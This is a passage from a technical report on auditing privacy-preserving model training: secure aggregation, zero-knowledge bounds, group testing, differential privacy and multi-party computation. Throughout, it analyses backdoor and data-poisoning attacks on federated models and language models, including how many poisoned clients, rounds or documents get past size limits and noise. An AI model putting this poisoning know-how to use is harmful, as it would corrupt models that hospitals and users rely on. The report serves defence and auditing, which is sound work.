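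Their protocol prevents this with masks. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. In the example, the masks are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 7 for B and C.

| Client | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +50 +20 | 71 |
| B | 2 | −50 +7 | −41 |
| C | 30 | −20 −7 | 3 |
| Sum | 33 | 0 | 33 |

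The sum is still 33, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. But C, the abnormal client, now sends the number closest to zero, and A looks like the outlier, so taking a median of these numbers would be pointless. In the real protocol the arithmetic also wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so a masked number on its own carries no information about the update behind it.

If a phone loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another encrypted fragments of the secrets behind the masks, and if enough clients remain, the server can reconstruct what is missing. The 2016 protocol tolerated the loss of a third of the clients. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each phone sent 1.73 times as much data as it would have without the protocol. In the 2017 version, every client shares secrets with every other, so the server's work grows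 with the square of the number of clients. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later version called SecAgg+ links each client to a limited number of others, which greatly reduces the overhead for large groups.

Secure aggregation makes auditing harder because the server can compute only the sum of the clients' contributions. A sum is a linear rule, so one malicious client can control the result, and the server cannot tell which client did so. Researchers have proposed several ways to restore some of the server's ability to check contributions, but each reveals extra information, needs more computation, or requires clients to trust another party.

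### Proofs that an update is within a limit

A limit on the size of each update works with secure aggregation, because each client can shrink an oversized update before masking it. A dishonest client will not do so. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires each client to attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is within the limit. The server learns nothing else about the update. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and knows which client sent it.

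On two image tasks, one dishonest client could plant a backdoor in a single round when the size of client updates was not limited. A suitable limit prevented this, even when the attacker knew the limit and adapted to it. However, the attack works again if the limit is too loose, and training slows if it is too tight. Lycklama and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the median of the update sizes that clients reported, because false reports cannot move the median far as long as most clients are honest.

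The proofs are slow to make. For 8,192 parameters, a client took 5.5 seconds to make a proof on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors, and the server took 0.57 seconds to check it. Both times grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a client would need almost eight days per round for a model with a billion parameters, and about 45 minutes for a small LoRA add-on with perhaps four million.

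Spot checks reduce the work of proving that an update is within the limit. Each client commits to its whole update before the server chooses which parameters the client must prove are within the limit. If 1 per cent of the parameters break the limit and the server checks 500, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Spot checks work for a limit on each parameter but not for a limit on the update's overall size.

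Other systems prove more than size. *EIFFeL* (2021) describes one that can enforce any check the network chooses. With 100 clients and 10 per cent poisoning, it trained a model to recognise handwritten digits as accurately as if there had been no poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per iteration. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) adds a test of direction. The client proves that its model *w*ᵢ is close to a reference model *w*ₛ, which the server has trained on clean data, in both distance and angle:

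‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ₛ‖ ≤ τₑ and cos(*w*ᵢ, *w*ₛ) ≥ τ꜀.

The server sets the thresholds τₑ and τ꜀. An honest hospital with unusual patients could fail this test, and because its update is hidden, the server's operators could not inspect it to find out why.

A size limit restrains one client much better than it restrains a group. If the limit is τ and *n* clients take part, one client can move the average by at most τ/*n*, but *m* clients acting together can move it by up to *m*τ/*n* because their updates don't partly cancel as honest ones do. In RoFL's digit task, with 30 clients per round, a backdoor aimed at ordinary images failed almost completely with two dishonest clients. With eight, the model gave the attacker's answer on more than half of the targeted images. On the other task, the attacker reached that level with 20 of 40 clients.

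A single client can still succeed if it takes part in every round and targets rare inputs, such as a 7 written in the European style. In tests, the size limit only slowed this attack down. The model gave the wrong answer on half of the targeted images after 75 rounds on the digit task and after 500 on the other. Few honest clients had such images, so their updates did little to correct the mistake. Lycklama and colleagues argue that a size limit cannot prevent this without also preventing the model from learning genuine rare cases.

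### Showing the server small groups

The server could instead see the sum of the updates from each small group of clients. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides the clients into groups at random in each round, without telling them who is in which group, and discloses the group sums so that the server can look for anomalies. Small groups help because a bad update is easier to detect in the sum of three updates than in the sum of a hundred.

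If the groups overlap, the server can also work out who is responsible, much as laboratories pool blood samples to find the infected one. *FedGT* (2023) applies this idea, known as group testing. Suppose nine hospitals are arranged in a three-by-three grid and the server receives the sum of the updates for each row and each column. If one hospital is malicious, one row and one column look abnormal, and the malicious hospital is where they cross. The server cannot calculate any single hospital's update from these six sums. But if two hospitals in different rows and columns are malicious, the server is left with four suspects, two of them innocent.

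Group size determines the balance between privacy and auditing. Groups of one give no protection, and a single group of all clients is ordinary secure aggregation. In a group of three, any two members who collude with the server can subtract their own updates from the group's total to obtain the third member's. FedGT identified malicious clients in experiments on handwritten digits, everyday photographs and skin lesions, in networks of organisations rather than phones. Those experiments used poisoned data, so they are weaker evidence about clients that tamper with their updates directly.

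This approach suits a hospital network quite well because it needs no elaborate proofs and the members can agree on the group size in advance. An auditor should check that the members also agreed on how to treat a suspected member, because some suspects will be honest hospitals with unusual patients.

### Two servers and encrypted scores

In a two-server design, each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. An update of 30 might become 112 and −82. Neither part reveals the update on its own, but the servers can jointly compute more than a sum, including filters. The clients have to trust the two operators not to combine their parts. A regulator or an auditor could run one of the servers and so participate directly in the filtering without seeing any hospital's update.

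In ELSA, a well-known design of this type, clients prove that their updates are within range and the two servers check each other's work, according to *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025). Herath and colleagues consider ELSA too slow for small devices. Their own system, which filters clients in groups and keeps a running credit score for each, added 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 kilobytes per round. They tested it with up to 30 per cent of clients sending noise or flipping labels, but not with clients planting backdoors.

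Some two-server designs calculate an encrypted similarity score, which measures how closely each update points in the same direction as a reference. The servers can then exclude low-scoring updates without decrypting them. These designs have a poor record on privacy. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found that a single compromised client in one of them, ShieldFL, could recover every other client's update because ShieldFL hid all the updates behind the same random noise. Herath and colleagues found a similar flaw in LSFL, where one client and one server could expose everyone else. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that found leaks in a third design, PEFL.

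Their designers had said that all three systems were private. An auditor who has to approve such a system should look for an independent analysis. Wu and colleagues repaired the leak, but in their version one malicious server can still falsify the filtering. Patients' data would stay private, but the auditor would have no guarantee that the servers had excluded a poisoned update.

### Tests run by clients

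Clients have real data to test the model on, which the server lacks. *BaFFLe* (2020) assumes that nobody can block poisoned updates without inspecting each one, so it uses clients' feedback to judge whether the shared model has acquired a backdoor. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), clients examine one another's models and vote on which look suspicious. They do this inside secure enclaves so that no client can read another's model, and every client therefore needs hardware that supports enclaves.

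In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025), clients report the shared model's loss, a measure of its error, on their own records. If the average loss rises by more than 25 per cent, the server discards the round and returns to the last good model. It also cuts the reputation of everyone who took part by 15 per cent, which makes them less likely to be chosen again. Honest clients regain their reputation in later rounds, but an attacker keeps losing it by taking part in more bad rounds. In a trial with 12 clients, one of which sent random noise, the model still reached about 80 per cent accuracy, while ordinary averaging failed completely.

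*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) describes a method that relies on each client's report of its own training loss. The method needs little computation and leaves secure aggregation intact. In a test with five clients, one of them malicious, it raised accuracy from 41 to 84 per cent. However, it is designed to detect obvious sabotage. A good backdoor hardly changes the loss on ordinary records, so the method would not detect it. A malicious client could probably also escape detection by reporting believable losses.

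Clients can also test the server. A dishonest server can send one hospital a model built mainly from that hospital's own updates, which makes the hospital's later updates reveal more about its patients. In experiments in *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026), this raised the AUC of a membership inference test on one set of medical images from 0.751 to 0.969. Their defence is for a client to add a small, known distortion to its own training data. Honest averaging should dilute the distortion, so if it comes back at full strength, the server is probably favouring that client. The tests detected the dishonest server within one or two rounds, with F1 scores (which reflect both misses and false alarms, with 1 being perfect) of up to 0.7.

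An auditor who finds mislabelled images or a trigger in a hospital's archive should therefore ask whether the hospital put them there as a test. Hospitals could help by registering such tests with the auditor beforehand.

### How serious is the threat?

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in experiments that one client, in one round, could give the shared model a backdoor that worked every time. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 dishonest ones were enough for the backdoor to work half the time. An attacker who could only poison the training data, without tampering with updates, needed 400 dishonest participants for the same result.

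Shejwalkar and three colleagues, two of the four from Google, replied that most research assumed far too many dishonest clients. Studies commonly let an attacker control 20 to 50 per cent of them. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25 per cent would mean controlling 250 million phones. Shejwalkar's group proposed more realistic ceilings of 0.1 per cent of clients for attackers who poison data and 0.01 per cent for attackers who break into devices and tamper with updates. With plain averaging and no defence, the strongest attacks they tried at those levels had the following effects on accuracy.

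| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Tampered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Without defences, compromising 0.01 per cent of clients can reduce a model's accuracy by nine or ten points, which is not negligible. But with simple defences, such as a limit on the size of each client's update, compromising even 1 per cent of clients usually reduces accuracy by less than one point. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that elaborate defences are unnecessary in production.

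Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion covers only attacks that lower accuracy in general, and excludes backdoors. The backdoor that needed 8 participants out of 80,000 used 0.01 per cent of clients, exactly their ceiling for tampering, so a scarcity of dishonest clients is not enough to rule out a backdoor. The ceiling is also not a physical limit. At their estimate of about $25 a phone, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, plus the considerable expense of running them undetected. The combination of few dishonest clients, random selection and a size limit protects a phone network. RoFL's results support this, since the backdoors that got past the limit needed either many clients in one round or one client in round after round, and random selection makes both unlikely.

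The two groups also disagree about which attacks are harder to notice. Lycklama and colleagues expect an operator to notice a general loss of accuracy eventually, because the model stops improving. Shejwalkar and colleagues answer that an operator whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85. Both views are plausible, and to determine which is right for a particular model, an auditor needs an independent estimate of how accurate it should be.

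This reassurance does not extend to hospital networks. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect on overall accuracy in networks of up to 100 organisations, and they considered tampering unlikely where contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software. But one hospital in a network of 20 to 50 makes up 2 to 5 per cent of the clients and takes part in every round. In RoFL's experiments, a client with about that share planted a backdoor on rare inputs despite the size limit. Poisoned records alone, which contracts and well-maintained software would not stop, achieved at least half the effect of tampering. The experiments used small image models, so the number of rounds will differ elsewhere, but an auditor of a hospital network should assume that a single bad member can do damage.

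Research since 2025 has not resolved the dispute. Herath and colleagues tested with up to 30 per cent of clients misbehaving, and Bhaskar and colleagues with one client in five. Such shares are unrealistic for networks of phones, although one bad member in five could occur in a very small consortium. The experiments on both sides used small models, and none involved fine-tuning a large language model across many clients. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share when one developer fine-tunes a language model. If the same is true when a server averages many clients' updates, the percentage of misbehaving clients would be a poor guide to the risk.

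According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, production systems in 2021 used only averaging to combine contributions. These systems included Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit models of the Chinese bank WeBank. Google has since moved its keyboard training into secure enclaves, where a program could in principle inspect each contribution without showing it to anyone. An auditor should ask any operator which rule it uses today, whether it enforces a size limit on contributions, and whether it relies on the clients to respect that limit.

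### Tracing a behaviour back to a client

Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026) argue in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* that determining who caused a federated model to misbehave requires evidence that others can verify of who acted, what changed and when. A developer that trains on its own data may have this evidence in its logs, but a federated network has it only if its members decided before training began to keep it.

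The most useful record is a copy of the shared model after every round. The auditor can test these copies for a bad behaviour and find the round in which it appeared. If the server also kept the individual updates, the auditor can recalculate that round, leaving out one client at a time, and see whose absence removes the behaviour. This is convincing evidence, but keeping the updates is dangerous because researchers have rebuilt training images from such updates.

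Under secure aggregation, the auditor has only the sums and the lists of participants, but in a large network the lists can help identify a suspect. RoFL's digit task had 3,383 clients, of which the server chose 30 per round. If the behaviour strengthened sharply in two rounds, the expected number of innocent clients in both is 3,382 × (30/3,383)², or about 0.27. A client on both lists is therefore a strong suspect, and its presence in a third such round would leave little doubt. The method fails if the behaviour builds up gradually over many rounds. It also fails in a hospital network where every member takes part in every round, because all the lists are the same.

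A network of hospitals can use commitments as a compromise between privacy and auditing. In every round, each hospital sends the server a signed commitment to its update and keeps a copy of the update. If something goes wrong, an authorized auditor can ask the hospitals to reveal their updates from the suspect rounds and check them against the commitments. This prevents a hospital from substituting a cleaner update, and updates are exposed only if there is an investigation. The hospitals do have to store their updates, and their agreement should cover what happens if one of them claims to have lost its copy.

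The audit record should also cover the server's conduct. Mohammed and colleagues warn that a compromised server can change how much weight it gives each client, send different models to different clients, or collude with a client to plant a backdoor. An auditor who relies entirely on the server's logs could blame a hospital for something the operator did. If each client keeps a signed copy of every model it receives, the auditor can compare the copies to check whether the server sent every client the same model.

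Identifying which client sent the update does not establish intent. The update may have come from poisoned records, a faulty scanner, or software that altered it after honest training. To narrow down the cause, the auditor needs the hospital to repeat the training on the records it held at the time and check whether this produces the same update. If it does, the cause is in the records, and someone with permission to read them will have to inspect them.

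## Differential privacy: what the noise hides and what it leaves visible

Secure aggregation hides what each client contributes, but the finished model can still reveal its training data. Differential privacy reduces this leakage by limiting how much any one record can change the model. The limit also reduces the harm a poisoned record can do, but it leaves an auditor less evidence of that record in the model.

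### The definition and the limit on membership tests

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Because training involves random choices, the same dataset can produce many different models. M(D) is the model that results from training on D, and S is any set of possible models, such as all those that misread a certain kind of scan. In the form used by Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

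Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. This limit is about 2.7 when ε is 1, 7.4 when ε is 2 and almost 3,000 when ε is 8.

Suppose that training without a certain poisoned record would produce a model with a particular backdoor once in 1,000 attempts. At epsilon 2, adding the record can raise that rate to at most about 7.4 in 1,000.

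Now suppose S is the set of models for which an auditor's membership test gives a positive result. If the record was in the training data, the probability of S is the test's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability of S is the false-positive rate. The definition then becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At epsilon 2, a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can identify at most about 7.4 per cent of training records. At epsilon 4 the ceiling is 55 per cent, and at epsilon 8 it is so close to 100 per cent that it barely limits the test. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives this kind of limit from the definition of differential privacy. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that the limits are equivalent to the definition, so a training method that keeps every possible test within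 them is differentially private.

Differential privacy limits what an auditor can learn from the model, and better questions or interpretability tools cannot get around that limit. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no later computation on the output can weaken the guarantee, provided that the computation does not use the training data again. The limit applies only to evidence in the model, so it does not restrict an auditor who has the training logs or the records themselves.

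For a single document that a language model saw once, the ceiling at epsilon 2 makes little difference to the auditor, because even without differential privacy, Banaei and colleagues' tests caught fewer than one in ten such documents at the same false-alarm rate. Tests on differentially private models usually fall well short of the ceiling. When Ge and colleagues trained small models on photographs and shopping records, the AUC of one recent membership test fell from 0.62 without differential privacy to 0.51 and 0.52 at epsilon 2, almost the same as guessing.

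### How DP-SGD works

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Each training step has six parts.

1. The program picks a batch of *B* examples at random.
2. For each example *i*, it computes a separate gradient *g*ᵢ, which shows how the model's error on that example depends on each parameter.
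3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*, so that *g*ᵢ becomes *g*ᵢ × min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖). If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every parameter's total, and divides by *B*.
5. It changes the model's parameters a little in the direction that this noisy average indicates will reduce the error.
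6. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and training stops before the total exceeds the agreed epsilon.

Clipping ensures that one example can shift the gradient sum by at most *C*, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. The model can still learn a pattern that thousands of examples share, because their gradients point the same way and add up to far more than the noise. For the same reason, differential privacy offers little protection against value-shaping content spread over thousands of documents.

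Adding up the epsilons of every step in a long training run would give an enormous total. Better accounting methods give a much lower one, partly because each record appears in only a few batches and nobody outside knows which. An auditor can recalculate the total from delta, the sampling rate, the number of steps and the noise multiplier σ, without seeing any records. This checks only the arithmetic, so the auditor still needs evidence that the program ran with those settings.

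### Why 250 documents escape the guarantee

The definition covers one record at a time. An attacker can turn a clean dataset into one with *k* poisoned records by adding them one at a time, and each addition can multiply the probability of a backdoor by up to e^ε. The guarantee for the group therefore has a parameter of *k* × ε, and the allowance delta grows too.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. For a group that size, an epsilon of 2 per document becomes 500, and the multiplier becomes e⁵⁰⁰, a number with 218 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, a limit this loose gives no protection. If a clean training run had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the backdoor, even seven poisoned documents would raise the limit above 1, because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million.

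The same arithmetic can help auditors, because the 7.4 per cent ceiling does not apply when they test a suspect batch of 250 documents together instead of one at a time. We cannot tell from the mathematics whether such a test would work on a model trained with this much noise.

An attack does not necessarily succeed when the guarantee is empty. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to classify sentences as positive or negative. They poisoned between 6 and 3,367 of the 67,349 training records and measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's answer.

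| Poisoned records | Without differential privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

At epsilon 8, the group guarantee for 67 records is 536, which is as uninformative as the guarantee for 250 documents at epsilon 2. Yet DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor with 67 poisoned records, though it made practically no difference with 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain that a few poisoned records are outliers, which clipping and noise suppress, while thousands of them have gradients that reinforce one another. An auditor should therefore be wary of any claim about poisoning and differential privacy that rests on a single poisoning rate.

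The protection lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at epsilon 8 and up to 7.6 at epsilon 1. Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place. It kept the backdoor's success rate at about 8 per cent or less however many records they poisoned, and lowered accuracy by about two points. ONION has to process the text of the training records, and it works best against triggers that look odd, as this one did.

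The table does not give a reliable threshold for other models. Although 250 falls between 67 and 673, fine-tuning on short sentences is very different from training a large model from scratch. Waheed and colleagues also cite two studies that used simple or small models. In one, private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones. The other credited the benefit to clipping alone, at epsilons too high to give meaningful privacy. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports an attack that makes a model memorise other people's records, and the effect persists under DP-SGD at noise levels that leave the model useful. Differential privacy is best regarded as a partial defence against small amounts of poison.

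### Who adds the noise

What an auditor can inspect depends on who adds the noise. Suppose 100 hospitals train a model together, and the sum of their updates needs noise with a standard deviation of 10.

With central noise, a trusted party collects the contributions and adds noise of 10 once. NIST notes that this method needs the least noise and so gives the most accurate results, but people must trust whoever holds the data. Central noise doesn't prevent an inspection, because a developer that holds all the records can still show them to an auditor. In federated learning, the central party is the server, which can compare the hospitals' updates before it adds the noise.

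With local noise, each of the 100 hospitals adds noise of 10 before sending its update. The independent noise partly cancels, but the sum still has noise of √100 × 10 = 100, ten times as much as with central noise. Only the hospitals hold the original updates, so an auditor would have to get them from the hospitals.

Distributed noise lies between these arrangements. Each hospital adds noise of 1, which gives √100 × 1 = 10 in the sum. A single update with so little noise would reveal too much, so the hospitals also use secure aggregation to hide the individual updates. According to NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, this protects the trained model's output even if the server is malicious, as long as every participant adds its noise correctly. If 30 of the 100 hospitals left theirs out, the noise in the sum would fall to √70, or about 8.4, and the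 server could not tell which hospitals were responsible. An auditor at the server sees only a noisy total, less than in either of the other arrangements.

### Noise against backdoors, and noise as a disguise

Early experiments suggested that noise would help against dishonest clients. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 2,400 clients. The server chose 24 clients per round, always including one attacker. Without a defence, the attacker's backdoor worked 88 per cent of the time. At epsilon 3, it worked 10 per cent of the time with local noise and 6 per cent with central noise.

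Much of this protection against backdoors probably came from clipping, which limits the size of each update. When Naseri and colleagues used clipping alone, the tighter of their two limits cut the backdoor's success to 7 per cent and left the model's accuracy at about 90 per cent. Central noise reduced accuracy to 78 per cent, and local noise to below 70. Clipping alone would therefore be better for a network that only needs protection against backdoors, although it gives no privacy.

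The epsilons for local and central noise are also not comparable, because in these experiments local noise protected individual records, while central noise protected everything a client contributed. When the attackers did not add local noise, their backdoor worked better than it did without a defence, probably because the noise weakened only the honest updates.

More recent work is less encouraging about local noise. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) let attackers control 2 of 20 clients in a digit-recognition task at epsilon 13. Under one common protocol, the model's error rate rose from about 5 per cent to between 85 and 89 per cent, although clients that sent only random noise raised it to 31 per cent. In the attack that produced the 85 per cent figure, the dishonest clients clipped their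 gradients and added noise as the protocol requires, so proof that a client added its noise does not show that the client is honest.

Filters did not reliably solve the problem. With 3 dishonest clients out of 20, the error rate exceeded 60 per cent under two of the three protocols tested, even though the server used Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates. With the trimmed mean, the error rate was as high as 90 per cent on the digits. The third protocol, which reduces every parameter to one of two values, resisted the attacks on the simpler tasks until attackers controlled 20 to 25 per cent of clients.

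Stronger privacy made the filters easier to defeat. At epsilon 0.75, attackers needed to control only 5 to 10 per cent of clients to defeat them under the two weaker protocols, probably because noise scatters the honest updates and makes malicious ones harder to distinguish. However, Wang and colleagues assumed that attackers trying to evade a filter could intercept honest clients' noisy updates, which encryption in transit should make difficult.

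These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the attackers had different aims. Naseri's attacker tried to slip in a faint extra behaviour, which noise can drown out, whereas Wang's attackers tried to ruin the model, and an operator would soon notice an error rate of 85 per cent. The damage may still be permanent, because the operator cannot simply ask clients to train again once they have used up their agreed epsilon.

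### A language model trained with differential privacy

When Google released the one-billion-parameter VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch.

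This guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A long document may fill several sequences, and a document can appear in the training data up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. If information about one person appears in 50 sequences, the epsilon for that person is 50 × 2 = 100, which is too high for the formal guarantee to mean anything. An auditor who reads "epsilon 2" should always ask what unit it applies to.

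Sinha and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly or almost exactly. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found it in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. An auditor can sometimes show that a document was in an ordinary model's training data by getting the model to reproduce it, but VaultGemma's failure to reproduce a document is no evidence that the document was absent.

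Differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2 per cent, against 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On easy school science questions, the scores were 51.8 and 71.3 per cent. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2.

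When differential privacy keeps a model from learning a fact, the model sometimes makes a false statement instead. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, the software found support for 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3 1B's. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1 per cent, although the Wikipedia articles postdate its training. In fine-tuning experiments, differentially private models also tended to repeat the same false statements. A repeated false claim looks like a sign of poisoning, so an auditor should compare the suspect model with a clean one trained with a similar amount of noise.

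Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At epsilon 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at epsilon 13 or below the model did not learn even facts repeated that often. Isolated false facts planted by an attacker would presumably be just as hard to learn. But the training set was tiny, which makes the noise more damaging. Waheed and colleagues' backdoor still succeeded about half the time at epsilon 1 with 673 poisoned records.

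Many developers avoid most of the loss of accuracy from differential privacy by training a model on public data without it and applying it only when they fine-tune the model on sensitive data. NIST cites language models trained this way that were nearly as accurate as those trained without differential privacy. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Poisoned examples in the public data have their full effect, and membership tests on that data work as well as they would on a model trained without differential privacy.

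### Checking that the developer added the noise

Noise makes a model worse, so a developer has a reason to use less of it than promised. Ge and colleagues list several ways to do this, including weaker clipping, reused noise, larger batches than declared, and applying the protection in only some training steps. They also cite a report that one component of Apple's system ran with differential privacy switched off. NIST has published a guide to judging a developer's claims on paper, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

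An auditor who has only the model can sometimes disprove a developer's claim about epsilon but never confirm it. If a carefully controlled membership test identifies 20 per cent of training records with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, epsilon must be at least ln(20), or about 3.0, so a claim that epsilon is 2 is false. If the test identifies hardly any, the developer may have added the noise or the test may be weak, so confirming the claim requires evidence from the training itself.

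Ge and colleagues produce that evidence with a secure enclave, which holds the model, generates the noise and updates the parameters. Graphics processors outside the enclave compute, clip and add up the gradients, and the enclave repeats this work for randomly chosen steps to check the results. This design had an overhead of 4.4 to 14.9 per cent, whereas running all of the training in an enclave on an ordinary processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as standard DP-SGD on graphics processors. The researchers tested the design by fine-tuning fairly small language models, so the overhead for large ones is uncertain.

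Random checks catch frequent cheating much more reliably than rare cheating. If the enclave rechecks a share *p* of the steps and the developer cheats in *M* of them, the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ. With 5 per cent of steps rechecked, a developer who cheats 50 times has about a 92 per cent chance of being caught, and one who cheats five times has about a 23 per cent chance. The enclave must also tolerate small mismatches, because different processors round numbers differently. It keeps a running total of them so that a developer cannot hide a large deviation in many small ones.

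Ge and colleagues accept that a developer may cheat in fewer than 50 steps, which was less than 1 per cent of the steps in their language tasks. In their experiments, cheating in 50 steps caused no measurable extra leakage and improved the model by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was 2.3 points. But those attacks were designed to improve the model. In the worst case, a developer who used the same few steps to expose one person's record could make the true epsilon hundreds of times larger than the certified one. The certificate is therefore good evidence of privacy if the developer wants a more accurate model, but weak evidence if the developer wants to leak a particular record. It also doesn't show that the data were clean, because poisoned records can go through certified training like any others.

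A zero-knowledge proof can verify every step without relying on a chip maker. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a system called VeriDP, which proves that a developer clipped each example's gradient and added the declared noise. It handles models of up to 11.2 million parameters and takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core. Memory is the main constraint. For a hospital network with 10,000 scans and a small model, proving one pass through the data would take between about an hour and a day, which is practical. VaultGemma's training processed about 52 billion sequences, and the proof would take one core more than 500 years even at VeriDP's fastest speed, which it reached on far smaller models. For language models, an enclave is therefore currently the only practical way to check.

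## Training on encrypted data: auditing inputs that nobody can read

In federated learning, each hospital keeps its records in its own archive. Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption instead let hospitals hand over their records in a form that the training computers cannot read. An auditor with full access to those computers would see only random-looking numbers, so any check on the records has to run under the same protection.

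### How several parties compute on data that none of them sees

Multi-party computation often relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces called shares. Suppose hospital A has 12 patients with a rare cancer, hospital B has 25, and the hospitals want to know the total without revealing either figure. Three computers run by different organisations do the arithmetic. All numbers wrap around at 100, so 112 becomes 12. Each hospital picks two shares at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its number.

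| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 47 | 80 | 85 | 12 |
| Hospital B | 66 | 21 | 38 | 25 |
| Sum | 13 | 1 | 23 | 37 |

Each computer adds the two shares it holds, and the three results add up to 37. If computers 1 and 2 pool their shares of hospital A's number, they learn nothing about it, because the missing share could be anything from 0 to 99.

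Multiplying a secret by a public number is just as easy, since each computer multiplies its own share. To multiply two secrets, *x* and *y*, the computers have to exchange messages. They prepare shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c*. They then reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random because nobody knows *a* or *b*, and use their shares to calculate

*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*).

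With *x* = 5, *y* = 8, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, this gives 6 + 9 + 10 + 15 = 40. Training even a small neural network takes a vast number of these multiplications. As Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2021) explain in *Cerebro*, the program also has to compute both branches of every either-or decision that depends on secret data, because skipping one would reveal something about the inputs.

With homomorphic encryption, one company can do all the computing. The hospital encrypts its records, keeps the key, and receives an encrypted result that only it can decrypt. *EncFormer* (2026) notes that the heavy computation often includes a slow step called bootstrapping. Calculations add noise to the encrypted data, and bootstrapping refreshes the data before the noise makes it impossible to decrypt correctly.

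Either technique can be combined with differential privacy. According to *SoK*, the parties can generate the noise inside the encrypted computation, which is as accurate as adding it centrally but doesn't require a trusted party to hold the raw data.

### Correct results from dishonest inputs

The cryptography can guarantee that the computers ran the agreed program correctly on the inputs they received, but not that those inputs were accurate. If hospital A enters 60 instead of 12, the computers will correctly compute a total of 85.

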